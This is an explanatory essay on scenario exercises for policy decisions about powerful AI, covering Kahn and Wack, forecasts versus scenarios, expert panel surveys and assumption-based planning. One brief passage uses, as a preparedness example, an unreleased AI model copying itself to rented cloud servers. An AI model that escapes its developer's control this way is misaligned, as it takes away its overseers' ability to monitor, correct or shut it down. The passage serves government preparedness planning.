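# Scenario exercises for decisions about a future with powerful AI

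## What a scenario exercise is

A scenario is a coherent account of how events could unfold from stated assumptions, not a prediction that they will. In a scenario exercise, people choose the assumptions, work out what would follow, and draw lessons for a decision they face now. Governments, companies and research groups use these exercises to think about powerful AI, meaning systems that could do much or most of the cognitive work that people do.

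Suppose that by 2030 AI can do most of the work people now do remotely at a computer. What should a labour ministry do this year?

An exercise on that question has five parts: a decision, assumptions, reasoning, an output and a lesson for today. The decision is whether the ministry should spend this year's money and legislative time on a larger unemployment insurance system, on retraining places, or on neither. The assumptions include the sentence about 2030, but that sentence alone is not enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a technical capability exists and the later points when employers deploy it and when society changes. So the ministry also has to assume how fast employers would adopt the systems, and whether the people they replace would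 find other work.

Participants then work out what would follow. If firms stop hiring junior staff before they dismiss anyone, young people feel the effect first, and many of them have paid too little into unemployment insurance to claim it. If dismissals follow within a year or two, claims arrive faster than the offices can process them, while payroll tax receipts fall. The exercise produces this account, with whatever rough numbers the ministry can defend.

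The lesson is what the ministry should do differently this year, and Sarma and colleagues point to a plausible one. A government can wait for measured job losses before it increases payments, but fiscal room, retraining capacity and portable benefits (benefits that follow a worker from job to job) take years of legislation and administration to build. The ministry would therefore start building these now and leave the size of the payments open. The lesson can hold even if 2030 is the wrong year, but it assumes that workers could be displaced faster than the ministry can build these systems. If that assumption is wrong, the ministry will have spent money early that it could have used elsewhere.

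These parts can fail separately. A ministry may reason correctly from an assumption about AI adoption that employers would find unrealistic, or produce a convincing picture of 2030 that has no bearing on anything it can change.

### Kahn and Wack

The French government, RAND and the US military began using scenarios in the 1950s, and Royal Dutch/Shell brought them into business in the 1970s, according to *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). Herman Kahn is usually credited as the founder. He was a physicist who worked at RAND from 1947 to 1961 and then set up the Hudson Institute, a think tank that covered more than defence. *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures* (Farber and Lakhtakia, 2008) traces the method to the limits of probability. Earlier analysts would have assigned probabilities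 to the outcomes and looked for the choice with the best expected result, but there was no record of nuclear wars to base the probabilities on. Kahn instead worked through how such a war could begin and what would follow.

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener described scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that direct attention to "causal processes and decision-points". A scenario shows how a situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. The second part is the useful one for the labour ministry, which can use it to find the last point at which a new law would still make a difference.

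In *The Use of Scenarios*, a text adapted from that book, Kahn (1967) gave practical reasons for using scenarios. Analysts who stay with abstractions can avoid the details, because no particular set of details seems worth the trouble, but they can learn a good deal by looking closely at even a few arbitrary cases. When there are few historical examples, invented case histories can partly make up for the lack. A narrative also lets readers consider economics, politics and the temperament of individual leaders together.

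Kahn also responded to critics who thought scenarios were misleading because they were too remote from reality. He replied that nobody can be certain a scenario departs from a future that nobody knows, and that a bad scenario is a reason to reject that scenario but keep the method. This is fair, but it leaves plausibility as the main test of a scenario, and Kahn only partly trusted plausibility. Events that most observers would have called implausible beforehand do happen, so an analyst who considers only the most likely cases will miss some that matter.

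Pierre Wack, an economist, directed the business environment division of Shell's planning department from 1971 to 1981. In *Scenarios* (1985), he recalled an early trial of scenarios at Shell's French company. The planners did not know whether natural gas would be plentiful, or whether France would liberalise an oil regime that favoured national companies. Combining two answers to each question gave four scenarios, which led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. Wack came to call these "first-generation" scenarios, which identified the uncertainties but gave managers no basis for judging them.

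Wack concluded that planners had to separate what is uncertain from what is predetermined. Predetermined elements are mainly events that have already happened but whose consequences haven't arrived yet. For example, after heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows the river can say roughly when the water will reach the towns downstream. The labour ministry's planning also has predetermined elements, such as the fact that most of the people who will be working in 2030 have already left school, so a new school curriculum can do little for them.

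Wack also aimed to change managers' mental model of their business, which he called their "microcosm". Managers decide within this model, so a report that leaves it as it was won't change their decisions, however good the research. Shell's planners therefore wrote some scenarios to discredit an assumption. One scenario supposed that oil would stay abundant and listed the three "miracles" this required: large finds in every oil province at once, oil-producing countries happy to run down their reserves for money they could not usefully spend, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity. Shell's readiness for the 1973 oil shock later made the method famous.

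Chermack and colleagues trace today's standard method, which practitioners call intuitive logics, to both Kahn and Wack. But the two men's approaches imply rather different tests of success. An exercise in Kahn's style succeeds if the analyst finds branches and choices that nobody had considered, while one in Wack's style fails unless it changes how managers see the present.

### Predictive, explorative and normative scenarios

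People use the word "scenario" for quite different products. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts them by whether the user needs to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target.

A predictive scenario concerns what will happen, and often extends a trend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes half the time. Sarma and colleagues report that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They calculate that AI agents could carry out week-long subprojects by the late 2020s at that pace, or perhaps by late 2026 or early 2027 at the faster recent pace. They also cite METR's December 2025 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which put its horizon at nearly five hours, above the exponential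 trend. Events can confirm or refute such an extrapolation, so "forecast" is the better word for it. Börjeson and colleagues still count forecasts as scenarios because many practitioners do, though they note that Kahn and Wiener would have rejected this usage.

An explorative scenario describes what can happen. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) analysed stories by 119 EU residents about how generative AI could harm the news environment five years in the future. The writers were news consumers, technology developers and content producers. Each had about 300 words, and the researchers sorted the stories by the harms and remedies in them. Such a collection can reveal a harm that no expert had listed. It provides little evidence of how common that harm will be, because the researchers asked for negative impacts and offered a bonus for creativity, among other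 things.

A normative scenario starts from a desired end state and works backward to the steps needed to reach it. Aalto University's teaching material on futures studies describes this procedure, which planners call backcasting. The labour ministry might start with a 2030 in which nobody who loses a job to AI waits more than a month for income support. To achieve that, the benefit offices need tested software by 2029. The software depends on settled eligibility rules, which require parliament to pass a law in 2027 or 2028. This gives the ministry a schedule and sometimes shows that the first step is already late. The ministry has to assess separately whether the job losses will happen.

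### Deep uncertainty and the two-by-two grid

Explorative scenarios suit what planners call deep uncertainty, in which people may not even agree on which outcomes are possible. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a condition in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or do not agree on, how the main forces in a system interact, what probabilities to attach to them, or how to value the results. The labour ministry could face all three problems at once. Its economists may dispute whether automating a task destroys a job or changes it. They may have no agreed odds for 2030, and their ministers may differ on whether to protect jobs or incomes.

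Ordinary risk is easier to live with. Wack noted that Shell's managers regularly staked $5 million or $50 million on exploratory wells without knowing what they would find. But they had geological theories, data and comparable sites to judge by, and they knew how to spread the risk. Anyone planning for the labour market of 2030 has far less guidance of this kind.

Scenario builders commonly look for the few unknowns that matter most. In the procedure that Farber and Lakhtakia describe, a group starts from a specific issue, lists the influences close to it, then the wider forces behind those, and ranks them all by importance and uncertainty. A factor that is important to the decision and hard to predict is a critical uncertainty. Every scenario includes the predetermined elements, and the scenarios differ in how the critical uncertainties turn out. The group then has to explain why the elements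 of each scenario belong together.

Two critical uncertainties with two values each give a two-by-two grid of four scenarios. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) contains such a grid for 2030, with the pace of AI progress on one axis and how widely workers have the skills to use AI on the other. With more factors, planners can use morphological analysis, in which they list every combination and remove the inconsistent ones.

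| | Limited workforce readiness | Widespread workforce readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential AI progress | The Age of Displacement: firms automate faster than workers can retrain, and unemployment spikes | Supercharged Progress: many jobs disappear, but new occupations grow quickly |
| Incremental AI progress | Stalled Progress: patchy productivity growth, with gains concentrated where the expertise is | Co-Pilot Economy: people and AI work in teams, with little mass automation |

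A grid like this is easy to explain, and it shows the unwelcome cases alongside the comfortable ones. It is awkward for a labour ministry to use, though. The pace of AI progress is mostly outside the ministry's control, while workforce readiness depends partly on what the ministry does, so the columns mix circumstance with choice. The World Economic Forum also notes that there is no standard global measure of AI skills, which makes it hard to tell which column a country is in. The "no-regret" strategies it offers businesses for all four futures, such as aligning technology with talent or investing in data infrastructure, are so general that they could have been written without the grid. Wack's complaint about the French scenarios seems to apply here: crossing two obvious uncertainties is a start, but it is more useful to find out how the forces behind them operate.

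### Why planners use scenarios for AI

AI that matches people across most work would have no close precedent, and Sarma and colleagues conclude that historical analogies have limited value. Kahn recommended invented case histories for such situations.

Experts also disagree. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Some leaders of AI companies expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people, within one to four years. Different definitions explain part of the spread, but Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

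People have to make some choices before the disagreement ends. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) contrast two ways for a government to proceed. Under "predict-then-act", officials rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. Under "monitor-and-adapt", they work out what the state must be able to do across many possible futures, and revise the plan as conditions change. The argument against relying on prediction is that even the most probable scenario is unlikely to happen as described. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the government's preparations for one did not allow for the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms.

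A scenario can be useful even to people who don't expect it to happen. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself from its developer's computers to rented cloud servers. Officials can ask today who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what legal power would let that agency order a shutdown. If nobody can answer, they have found a gap that exists however unlikely this particular event is.

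A broad set of scenarios reveals more gaps than any government can afford to close. Mengesha and colleagues suggest giving priority to capabilities that help in many futures, and to cheap protection against the worst ones. This reduces the need for probabilities but doesn't quite remove it, because somebody still has to decide which futures to include. Sarma and colleagues warn that if the shortest forecasts are right, much of the preparation they recommend would not be ready in time to help.

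### The kinds of evidence

Judging whether scenario exercises about AI are any good involves several questions, each needing different evidence. Conceptual argument can settle what a scenario claims and whether its conclusion follows from its assumptions. Decision analysis helps identify which assumptions would change the choice at hand. Planners can use a set of contrasting futures to check whether a plan holds up under different conditions. With a single dated timeline, writers commit to one path in enough detail for others to compare it with events. In a policy test, someone tries to write a plausible story in which a proposal succeeds, and learns from where the story breaks down. Role-played crises give some idea of how officials might behave under pressure and with poor information. Researchers need controlled experiments to learn how reading or writing a scenario affects a person's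 judgement, and records of what a ministry or company did to learn whether it then decided differently.

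## How a scenario differs from a forecast, a thought experiment and a story

The labour ministry's exercise began with the sentence "By 2030, AI can do most of the work people now do remotely at a computer." A forecaster who writes that sentence claims that it will come true, or gives it a probability such as 30%, and anyone can check the forecast in 2030. A scenario writer only supposes it, and says that if AI can do this work by 2030 and firms adopt it quickly, benefit claims will arrive faster than the offices can process them. A minister can accept that conditional claim and still think 2030 is far too early for AI to do this work.

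Planners need "if A, then B" to mean that B would follow in a world where A happened, because some mechanism connects them. This is a stronger claim than in elementary logic, where "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, so any conditional about a future that never arrives would be true. The ministry's mechanism is mostly arithmetic. An office that can process 10,000 claims a week and receives 40,000 falls 30,000 further behind every week. The ministry can check this now, from its own staffing figures and from earlier surges. When pandemic closures put millions of Americans out of work in the spring of 2020, many waited weeks or months for state unemployment offices to pay. The conditional claim can therefore be sound even if AI never gets that good.

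A conditional claim can also be true and still mislead the person who has to act on it. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander (2026) imagines someone asking in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The answer might be yes, because a bad economy helps them win and then continues, but a voter couldn't learn from that whether electing them harms the economy. Similarly, governments that expand retraining may see higher unemployment afterwards because they expand it when they expect layoffs. A forecaster can use that pattern, but the ministry needs to know what its own programme would change, so its scenario should give a cause for each step.

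Causal claims of this sort are hard to score because nobody can rerun, say, a labour market with one thing changed. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and machines predict events, is using the strategy game *Freeciv* to test AI forecasters on such claims. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

### Ten steps at 80%

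Suppose the ministry's analysts write a path of ten steps from today to the overloaded offices of 2030, and each step is 80% likely given that the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole path is the product of the ten:

0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%.

If a scenario has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, there is an 89% chance that events depart from it at some point. The chance that events are still following it falls to 41% after four steps. At 90% a step, the full scenario has a 35% chance of happening, and each step would have to be about 93% likely to give it an even chance. So even a careful, well-reasoned scenario probably won't happen, and its author can say so without embarrassment.

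The 11% is the probability of the whole path, but the lesson may depend on only part of it. If the case for portable benefits depends only on the first three steps, the probability that it applies is 51%. Other paths may also lead to overloaded offices. Five mutually exclusive paths of 11% each would together make that outcome 54% likely. The ministry would be wrong to dismiss overloaded offices because it doubts one path to them.

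The same multiplication can also produce estimates that are too low, because almost anything looks improbable when it is split into enough stages. In August 2015 Nate Silver, then editor of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave him about a 2% chance overall, but he won. A candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than anyone thought at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be higher than 50%. Each stage's probability has to be estimated on the assumption that the candidate survived the earlier ones, which is hard to do.

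A scenario exercise can survive a wrong date or the wrong company name. Other mistakes ruin it:

- The assumptions may contradict each other, as they would if half of all office staff lost their jobs within a year while payroll tax receipts held steady and nobody explained how.
- The analysts may assume what they set out to learn. If they write "retraining fails" into the first paragraph, the exercise can't tell the ministry whether to fund retraining.
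- They may get a step wrong on which the lesson depends. If young workers can in fact claim unemployment insurance after a few months' work, the ministry has planned for a gap that isn't there.

Some texts combine the two kinds of claim. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a dated story about the development of superhuman AI and gives predictive accuracy as its goal, so readers can fairly compare it with events. Scoring *AI 2040* that way would be less fair, because its purpose was to test a policy.

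### Thought experiments

A thought experiment keeps one assumption and leaves out nearly everything else. Galileo used one against the principle that heavier bodies fall faster. If a light stone is tied to a heavy one, the principle implies that the light stone should slow the heavy one, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair also weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should fall faster. The principle contradicts itself, so no physical experiment is needed to refute it.

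The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which converts everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. Bostrom used it to challenge the belief that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to want sensible things. No company would build such a machine, as critics sometimes object, but the argument doesn't depend on anyone building one. The example doesn't show how likely a disaster is or what a government should do first, and it leaves out the companies, laws and budgets that a government would need to think about.

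Other thought experiments work out how one assumption would affect a whole society. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson assumes that engineers learn to scan a human brain in fine detail and run a model of it on a computer, where it behaves as the original person would. He calls this copy an "em", short for emulation. He also assumes that ems become cheap before anyone builds human-level AI by other means, and then applies fairly standard economics, with help from physics, computer science and other social sciences.

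Hanson argues that firms can copy an em worker much as they copy a file, so they make many copies of the few most productive people. The supply of workers then grows as fast as the supply of computers. Competition among the copies pushes wages down to roughly the cost of running the hardware, which is too little for a biological human to live on. People who own land or shares do very well, while people who have only their labour to sell depend on someone's support. Because the economy can manufacture workers as well as machines, Hanson suggests it might double in size every month or so, compared with roughly every fifteen years today.

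Hanson's book has the coherence and detail of a scenario, but Hanson mostly wants to know what such a world would be like and doesn't start from a decision that anyone faces. A planner who borrowed the wage argument would also have to notice that it depends on nobody effectively restricting copying. Hanson generally assumes light regulation and strong competition. If the law let each em control how many copies of it firms could make, wages might stay well above the cost of hardware. Economics also developed around workers who take twenty years to raise, and it is unclear how much of it still applies when a worker can be copied in a minute.

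The premise looks less likely now than it did in 2016. The AI systems that do office work are language models, and nobody has emulated a human brain. But the copying argument is still useful even if ems never arrive. It depends only on firms being able to duplicate a worker cheaply, and an AI agent that could replace a whole employee would meet that condition as well as an em would.

### Fictional evidence

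A novelist, unlike a scenario writer, can include an event because the plot needs it and can leave the rules of the invented world unstated. *Anticipating futures* (Townend, Baden and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes fictional narratives, which explore possibilities and play with concepts, from analytical ones, in which specialists set out their conclusions for others to use. It places scenario planning in the analytical group.

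In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, objects to using such stories as a starting point for thinking about the future. He recalls that more than half the time, people first responded to the subject by mentioning the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Some defended the comparison by saying that nobody was claiming the films were true, and that since the writers had already put some thought into the future, there was no reason not to use it.

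Yudkowsky's answer is that screenwriters invent their cases and keep the ones that make good films, whereas people who reason from historical cases hope that those cases resemble the one they face. A film in which engineers find a fault during testing, delay the product and fix it would have too little plot, so audiences have seen many robot uprisings and very few successful recalls. The number of uprisings they remember is therefore evidence of what audiences like to watch, rather than of how likely an uprising is.

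A story also has to pick one outcome at every fork. An analyst can write that a machine is 70% likely to obey an order, but a story has to show the machine either obeying or not. Even readers who reject a film like *Terminator* tend to start from it. They ask whether AI will rebel as it does in the film, adjust the answer up or down, and never consider possibilities that no film has covered. This last effect seems the most damaging for planners, because it can distort an exercise even when everyone present agrees that the film is nonsense.

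Part of this objection also applies to scenarios. The labour ministry's analysts made up their events and had to choose one outcome at each fork. But they can write down their assumptions, give a reason for each step, and draw only conclusions that depend on those reasons, which a novelist has no duty to do. A reader can then change an assumption and work out what else has to change. If the analysts skip this work, Yudkowsky's objection applies to them in full.

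Defenders of narrative usually reply that writing one forces writers to fill gaps they could skip in an abstract argument. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a similar reason for how they wrote *AI 2027*. They found that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, so they tried to be concrete and quantitative, even though that meant depicting only one of many possible futures. Kahn had earlier argued much the same about the neglect of details.

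A scenario can help the labour ministry find a gap that a policy's wording hides, without a forecast of how many people it will affect. For example, the policy might be that "workers displaced by AI will receive income support". An analyst writes a page about a freelance translator who has nine clients in March, six by June and two by October, because the others have started using an AI system and asking her to check its output at a third of the rate. The claim form requires the date on which her employment ended, but she has no date to give because nobody has dismissed her.

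A good story is little help in estimating how many such cases there will be. Experiments suggest that vivid detail can make an event feel more probable, although every added detail makes the full story less probable. Townend and colleagues, who consider narrative essential to thinking about the future, also warn that no single author controls a narrative once others take it up, and that others may distort or hijack it. For example, someone could cite the translator's story in a speech as proof that AI is destroying translation. To communicate uncertain conclusions, they advise separating what is known, what is probable, what rests on judgement and what is speculation. A scenario document could do this with a simple column in the margin.

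### The dispute over probabilities

When a whole path has only an 11% chance, many scenario planners would rather not print the number. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues describe the method taught at Oxford, in which a good scenario is "plausible, not probable". They hold that nobody can judge what is probable under deep uncertainty. The scenarios are meant to make managers examine their "ghost scenario", the future that their current strategy assumes.

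One of their cases is Unum Limited, which sells income protection and other employee benefits in Britain, so its business depends on how many people have employers. Its executives mostly expected current trends to continue, with moderate disruption from AI. In early 2025 the strategy team compared that expectation with three alternative accounts of Britain in 2040. The alternatives differed in whether AI mainly displaced jobs or created skilled ones, and in how far the government intervened in the labour market. Ramirez and colleagues report that the exercise clarified how these uncertainties might affect the strategy then under review.

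Probabilities might have got in the way. If the team had asked the executives to rank the four futures by likelihood, the executives would presumably have put the ghost scenario first, because they already believed it, and the meeting could have ended there. At the Finnish food company Fazer, the second case, managers began with questions such as what to do about a double-digit fall in sales. They ended up with a scenario in which climate change damages the crops the company buys and the countermeasures fail. Until then they had thought about climate change mainly in terms of cutting emissions.

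People who favour probabilities reply that budgets eventually have to be divided, and that those decisions imply probabilities even if nobody states them. Suppose a faster claims system costs a ministry €20 million and saves €200 million if AI displaces workers quickly, but saves nothing otherwise. The purchase breaks even if the probability of fast displacement is 10%. A ministry that buys the system is acting as though the probability is higher than that, and one that declines is acting as though it is lower. If the ministry states its estimate, colleagues can at least dispute it.

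Calling a scenario "plausible" also implies a rough probability. The Fazer team didn't write a scenario in which cocoa starts growing in Lapland next year, and that must be because it was too unlikely. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that bias and ignorance can affect judgements of plausibility, and both companies checked their material, Fazer with outside experts and Unum against original sources. But nobody can score a judgement of "plausible" afterwards, so a team whose sense of what is plausible is consistently too narrow may never find out.

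Forecasters can check whether their probabilities were accurate, and the results so far are mixed. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues checked probabilities that experts had given in 1988 and 1997 for events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. Long-range probabilities can therefore be informative on some subjects and tell us little on others, and the forecasters' own confidence is a poor guide to which.

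Recent forecasts of AI progress have consistently been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, who have been exceptionally accurate on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. According to Alexander, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it then did. These errors are a reason not to trust the numbers much, but writing them down is still useful because it lets people like Todd check them.

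The break-even calculation suggests how the two camps could work together. The ministry only needs to know whether the probability of fast displacement is above or below 10%, since it should buy the claims system whether the probability is 25% or 40%. The workshop can therefore choose futures on plausibility alone, so that none is ruled out early for seeming unlikely, and leave the argument about probabilities until there is a specific purchase with a known threshold. This approach fails when expert estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, or when the losses are so large that even a very small probability would justify action.

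### The expert panel's three scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to combine scenarios and forecasts in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It wrote three scenarios of what AI could do by the end of 2030, leaving open how widely people would use it. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it is an effective collaborator, and in the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

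In the panel's first survey, in 2025, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that the world most closely matched the rapid scenario, and 28% to choose the slow one, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the results. That leaves about 49% for the moderate scenario. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put three similar scenarios to a separate sample between October 2025 and February 2026. Their respondents gave rapid progress less weight:

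| Who answered | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, 2025 (expected share of panellists choosing each) | 28% | about 49% | 23% |
| Economists, Karger and colleagues | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters, Karger and colleagues | 45.0% | about 42% | 12.6% |
| General public, Karger and colleagues | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The institute originally reported the 23% in the first row as the chance of rapid progress. It changed the wording in late 2025 after readers pointed out that its question had been about shares of a future vote. Suppose one expert is sure that the panel will split in 2030, with 23% choosing rapid and most of the rest choosing moderate. This expert believes there is almost no chance that rapid will be the panel's main verdict. Another expert sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose rapid and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer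 23%, but a planner would want to treat them very differently.

Respondents also have only three scenarios to choose from. Someone who expects AI to stall completely has to choose the slow scenario, and someone who expects far more progress than the rapid scenario describes has to choose the rapid one. The percentages show how respondents divided their expectations among these three descriptions, so they give less information than a full distribution over what AI might do.

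Expectations have risen since, and the 23% from 2025 may well be out of date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), respondents who had also answered nine months earlier raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040. On a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The median expert in the same survey predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

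In its latest surveys the institute has mostly used the scenarios as conditions, asking respondents to suppose slow or rapid progress by 2030 and then forecast something else. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert forecast for 2050 gives an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity a 1% chance if progress is slow and a 5% chance if it is rapid. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, from a survey in June and July 2026, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 after slow progress and 500,000 after rapid progress. The forecasts of average life satisfaction worldwide hardly differ between the two scenarios.

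Officials can use a scenario's probability to combine these conditional forecasts into an overall risk. If a government gives rapid progress a weight of 10% and treats everything else as slow, its overall catastrophe risk by 2050 is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.4%. Raising the weight to 50% roughly doubles the risk, to 3%. At 25% the risk is 2%, which matches the experts' forecast without any scenario assumed, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The match is partly luck, since the calculation omits the moderate scenario and medians from separate questions needn't be consistent, but the calculation still gives officials something definite to debate.

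A government that slowed AI down wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk by the gap between 1% and 5%, because a world with rapid progress may also have weak regulation or an arms race, which could themselves cause some of the deaths. Alexander's election example has the same problem. The institute says only that the comparison lets it "partially identify" the additional risk.

Separating the condition from the consequence also helps to locate disagreements. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among experts about long-run outcomes concerned what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how capable AI would become. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist forecast annual growth of 3.5% for the late 2040s, and the median AI expert forecast 5.3%. Only 69 economists were in the final sample, and they were younger and more often European than those invited.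 The researchers partly corrected for these differences by weighting. If the finding holds, the labour ministry would learn more from studying how firms respond to capable AI than from another debate about when it will arrive.

The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute wrote four scenarios set in 2030, then had workshop teams forecast on related questions. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and the organisers warned readers not to treat the results as authoritative.

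### Questions to ask of a text

Many texts about the future of AI mix scenarios, forecasts, thought experiments and stories, sometimes on the same page, so it is better to ask the questions about a passage than about a whole book.

- What would prove the author wrong? If the answer is a date that passes without the event, the passage is a forecast. If the event would have to happen and then fail to have the stated effect, the author has made a conditional claim. A novelist can't be wrong in either way.
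- Can a reader find the assumptions and change one? In Hanson's book a reader can restrict copying and work out what happens to wages. In most films there is nothing to adjust.
- Why does this event come next? "Because the previous step would cause it" is a reason that others can examine. "Because otherwise the story would end here" is a good reason in a screenplay.
- If there is a percentage, what is it a percentage of? It could refer to a single step, to the whole path, to an outcome that many paths reach, or to the votes of a future panel.
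- Does anyone have to decide something? A thought experiment can end once the principle has failed or the consequences are clear. A scenario exercise has to get back to the ministry, with its budget and its claim form, and say which steps of the story its advice depends on.

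## Choosing assumptions that bear on a present decision

The labour ministry could make many assumptions about 2030, from chip prices to the mood of voters, but most would not affect whether it should buy a faster claims system this year. Planners have several ways to find the few that would, and one of the oldest starts from an existing plan.

### Assumption-based planning

In the 1980s the US Army did its long-range planning by extending current trends into a most likely future. This works badly when the trends break, as they did when the Soviet bloc collapsed. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes an alternative developed at RAND for the Army. Planners work out what the current plan assumes about the world and look for the assumptions that could fail.

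*Assumption-Based Planning* calls an assumption important if negating it would significantly change the plan. Dewar's 2002 book of the same title uses the clearer term "load-bearing". The test gives some unexpected results. The Army's draft doctrine assumed that American troops would fight alongside allies, and the Army had spent a great deal preparing for that. But the doctrine would stay the same in a war without allies, so the assumption isn't load-bearing. The doctrine also took for granted that American long-range weapons would be effective. That assumption is load-bearing, because the doctrine would be in serious trouble if the weapons were ineffective, and its documents never covered what to do in that case.

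Suppose the labour ministry plans to wait until claims rise before hiring more claims staff. The plan assumes that claims will rise slowly enough for the offices to hire in time. It may also assume that American companies will go on building the best AI models. The ministry could carry on as before if the second assumption failed, but it would have no plan if claims rose faster than the offices could hire.

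Unstated assumptions are the hardest to find and often the most dangerous. Dewar and colleagues suggest looking at the choices in a plan, because a choice usually reflects some belief about the world. An army's decision to favour attack over defence reveals more than a promise to train excellent soldiers, since no army would plan to train bad ones. In the ministry's plan, the phrase "when claims rise" implies that someone will notice the rise early.

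The planners then check which load-bearing assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event within the planning period could break them. To keep experts from just extending the present, Dewar's team asked 16 colleagues at RAND to imagine they had been asleep for 30 years. They chose ten yes-or-no questions about the world, such as whether the United States still acted as the world's policeman, and had to guess the Army's new role from the answers. Their questions showed which changes they thought would matter. The team compared these changes with 23 assumptions in the draft doctrine, eight of them unstated, and carried four vulnerable ones into full scenarios.

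Planners can respond to a vulnerable assumption in three ways. They can set a signpost, which is an event or threshold that shows the assumption is weakening. They can take a shaping action to make the assumption more likely to hold, or a hedging action to prepare for its failure. Dewar's example is a man with an unreliable car and a dinner date. Taking the car to a garage is a shaping action, and arranging in advance to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action. For the ministry, a law requiring large employers to announce layoffs six months ahead would be a shaping action, because it would slow the surge in claims. Training some tax officials to process claims would be a hedging action. A signpost might be two consecutive quarters of rising claims from translators and junior programmers.

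The ministry can't do all of this at once, and Dewar and colleagues give a test for what can wait. An action can wait if a signpost will give enough warning for it to take effect, or, when there will be no warning, if the ministry could still act quickly enough after the assumption had failed. Otherwise the ministry should consider acting now. If a signpost would appear six months before the assumption failed, the ministry could wait to start a six-week training course for tax officials, but not a claims system that takes two years to build.

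Shell's plans for the Troll gas field off Norway illustrate the method's logic, although Shell used its own scenario process. Dewar and colleagues take the story from Peter Schwartz, who had worked on Shell's scenarios. A multibillion-dollar platform made sense only if gas prices stayed high, which depended partly on Europe's informal agreement to buy no more than 35% of its gas from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners wrote a scenario in which the Soviet Union reformed and the limit no longer held. They listed people who might lead the reforms, including Mikhail Gorbachev, and watched what happened to them. As hedges, Shell cut the cost of the platform and avoided paying high prices for other oil companies. When oil prices collapsed, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. This is an insider's account of a success, and nobody knows what Shell would have done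 without the scenario.

Better evidence is hard to get. Dewar concedes that it is difficult to count the surprises a method has prevented. In late 2000 his team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue, which surprised the head of planning. The market fell before the company had worked out how to respond. Dewar and colleagues also note that following one plan over time proves nothing without a competing plan for comparison, so they rely on whether planners find the method useful. This is a weak test, because planners can find a method useful without making better decisions.

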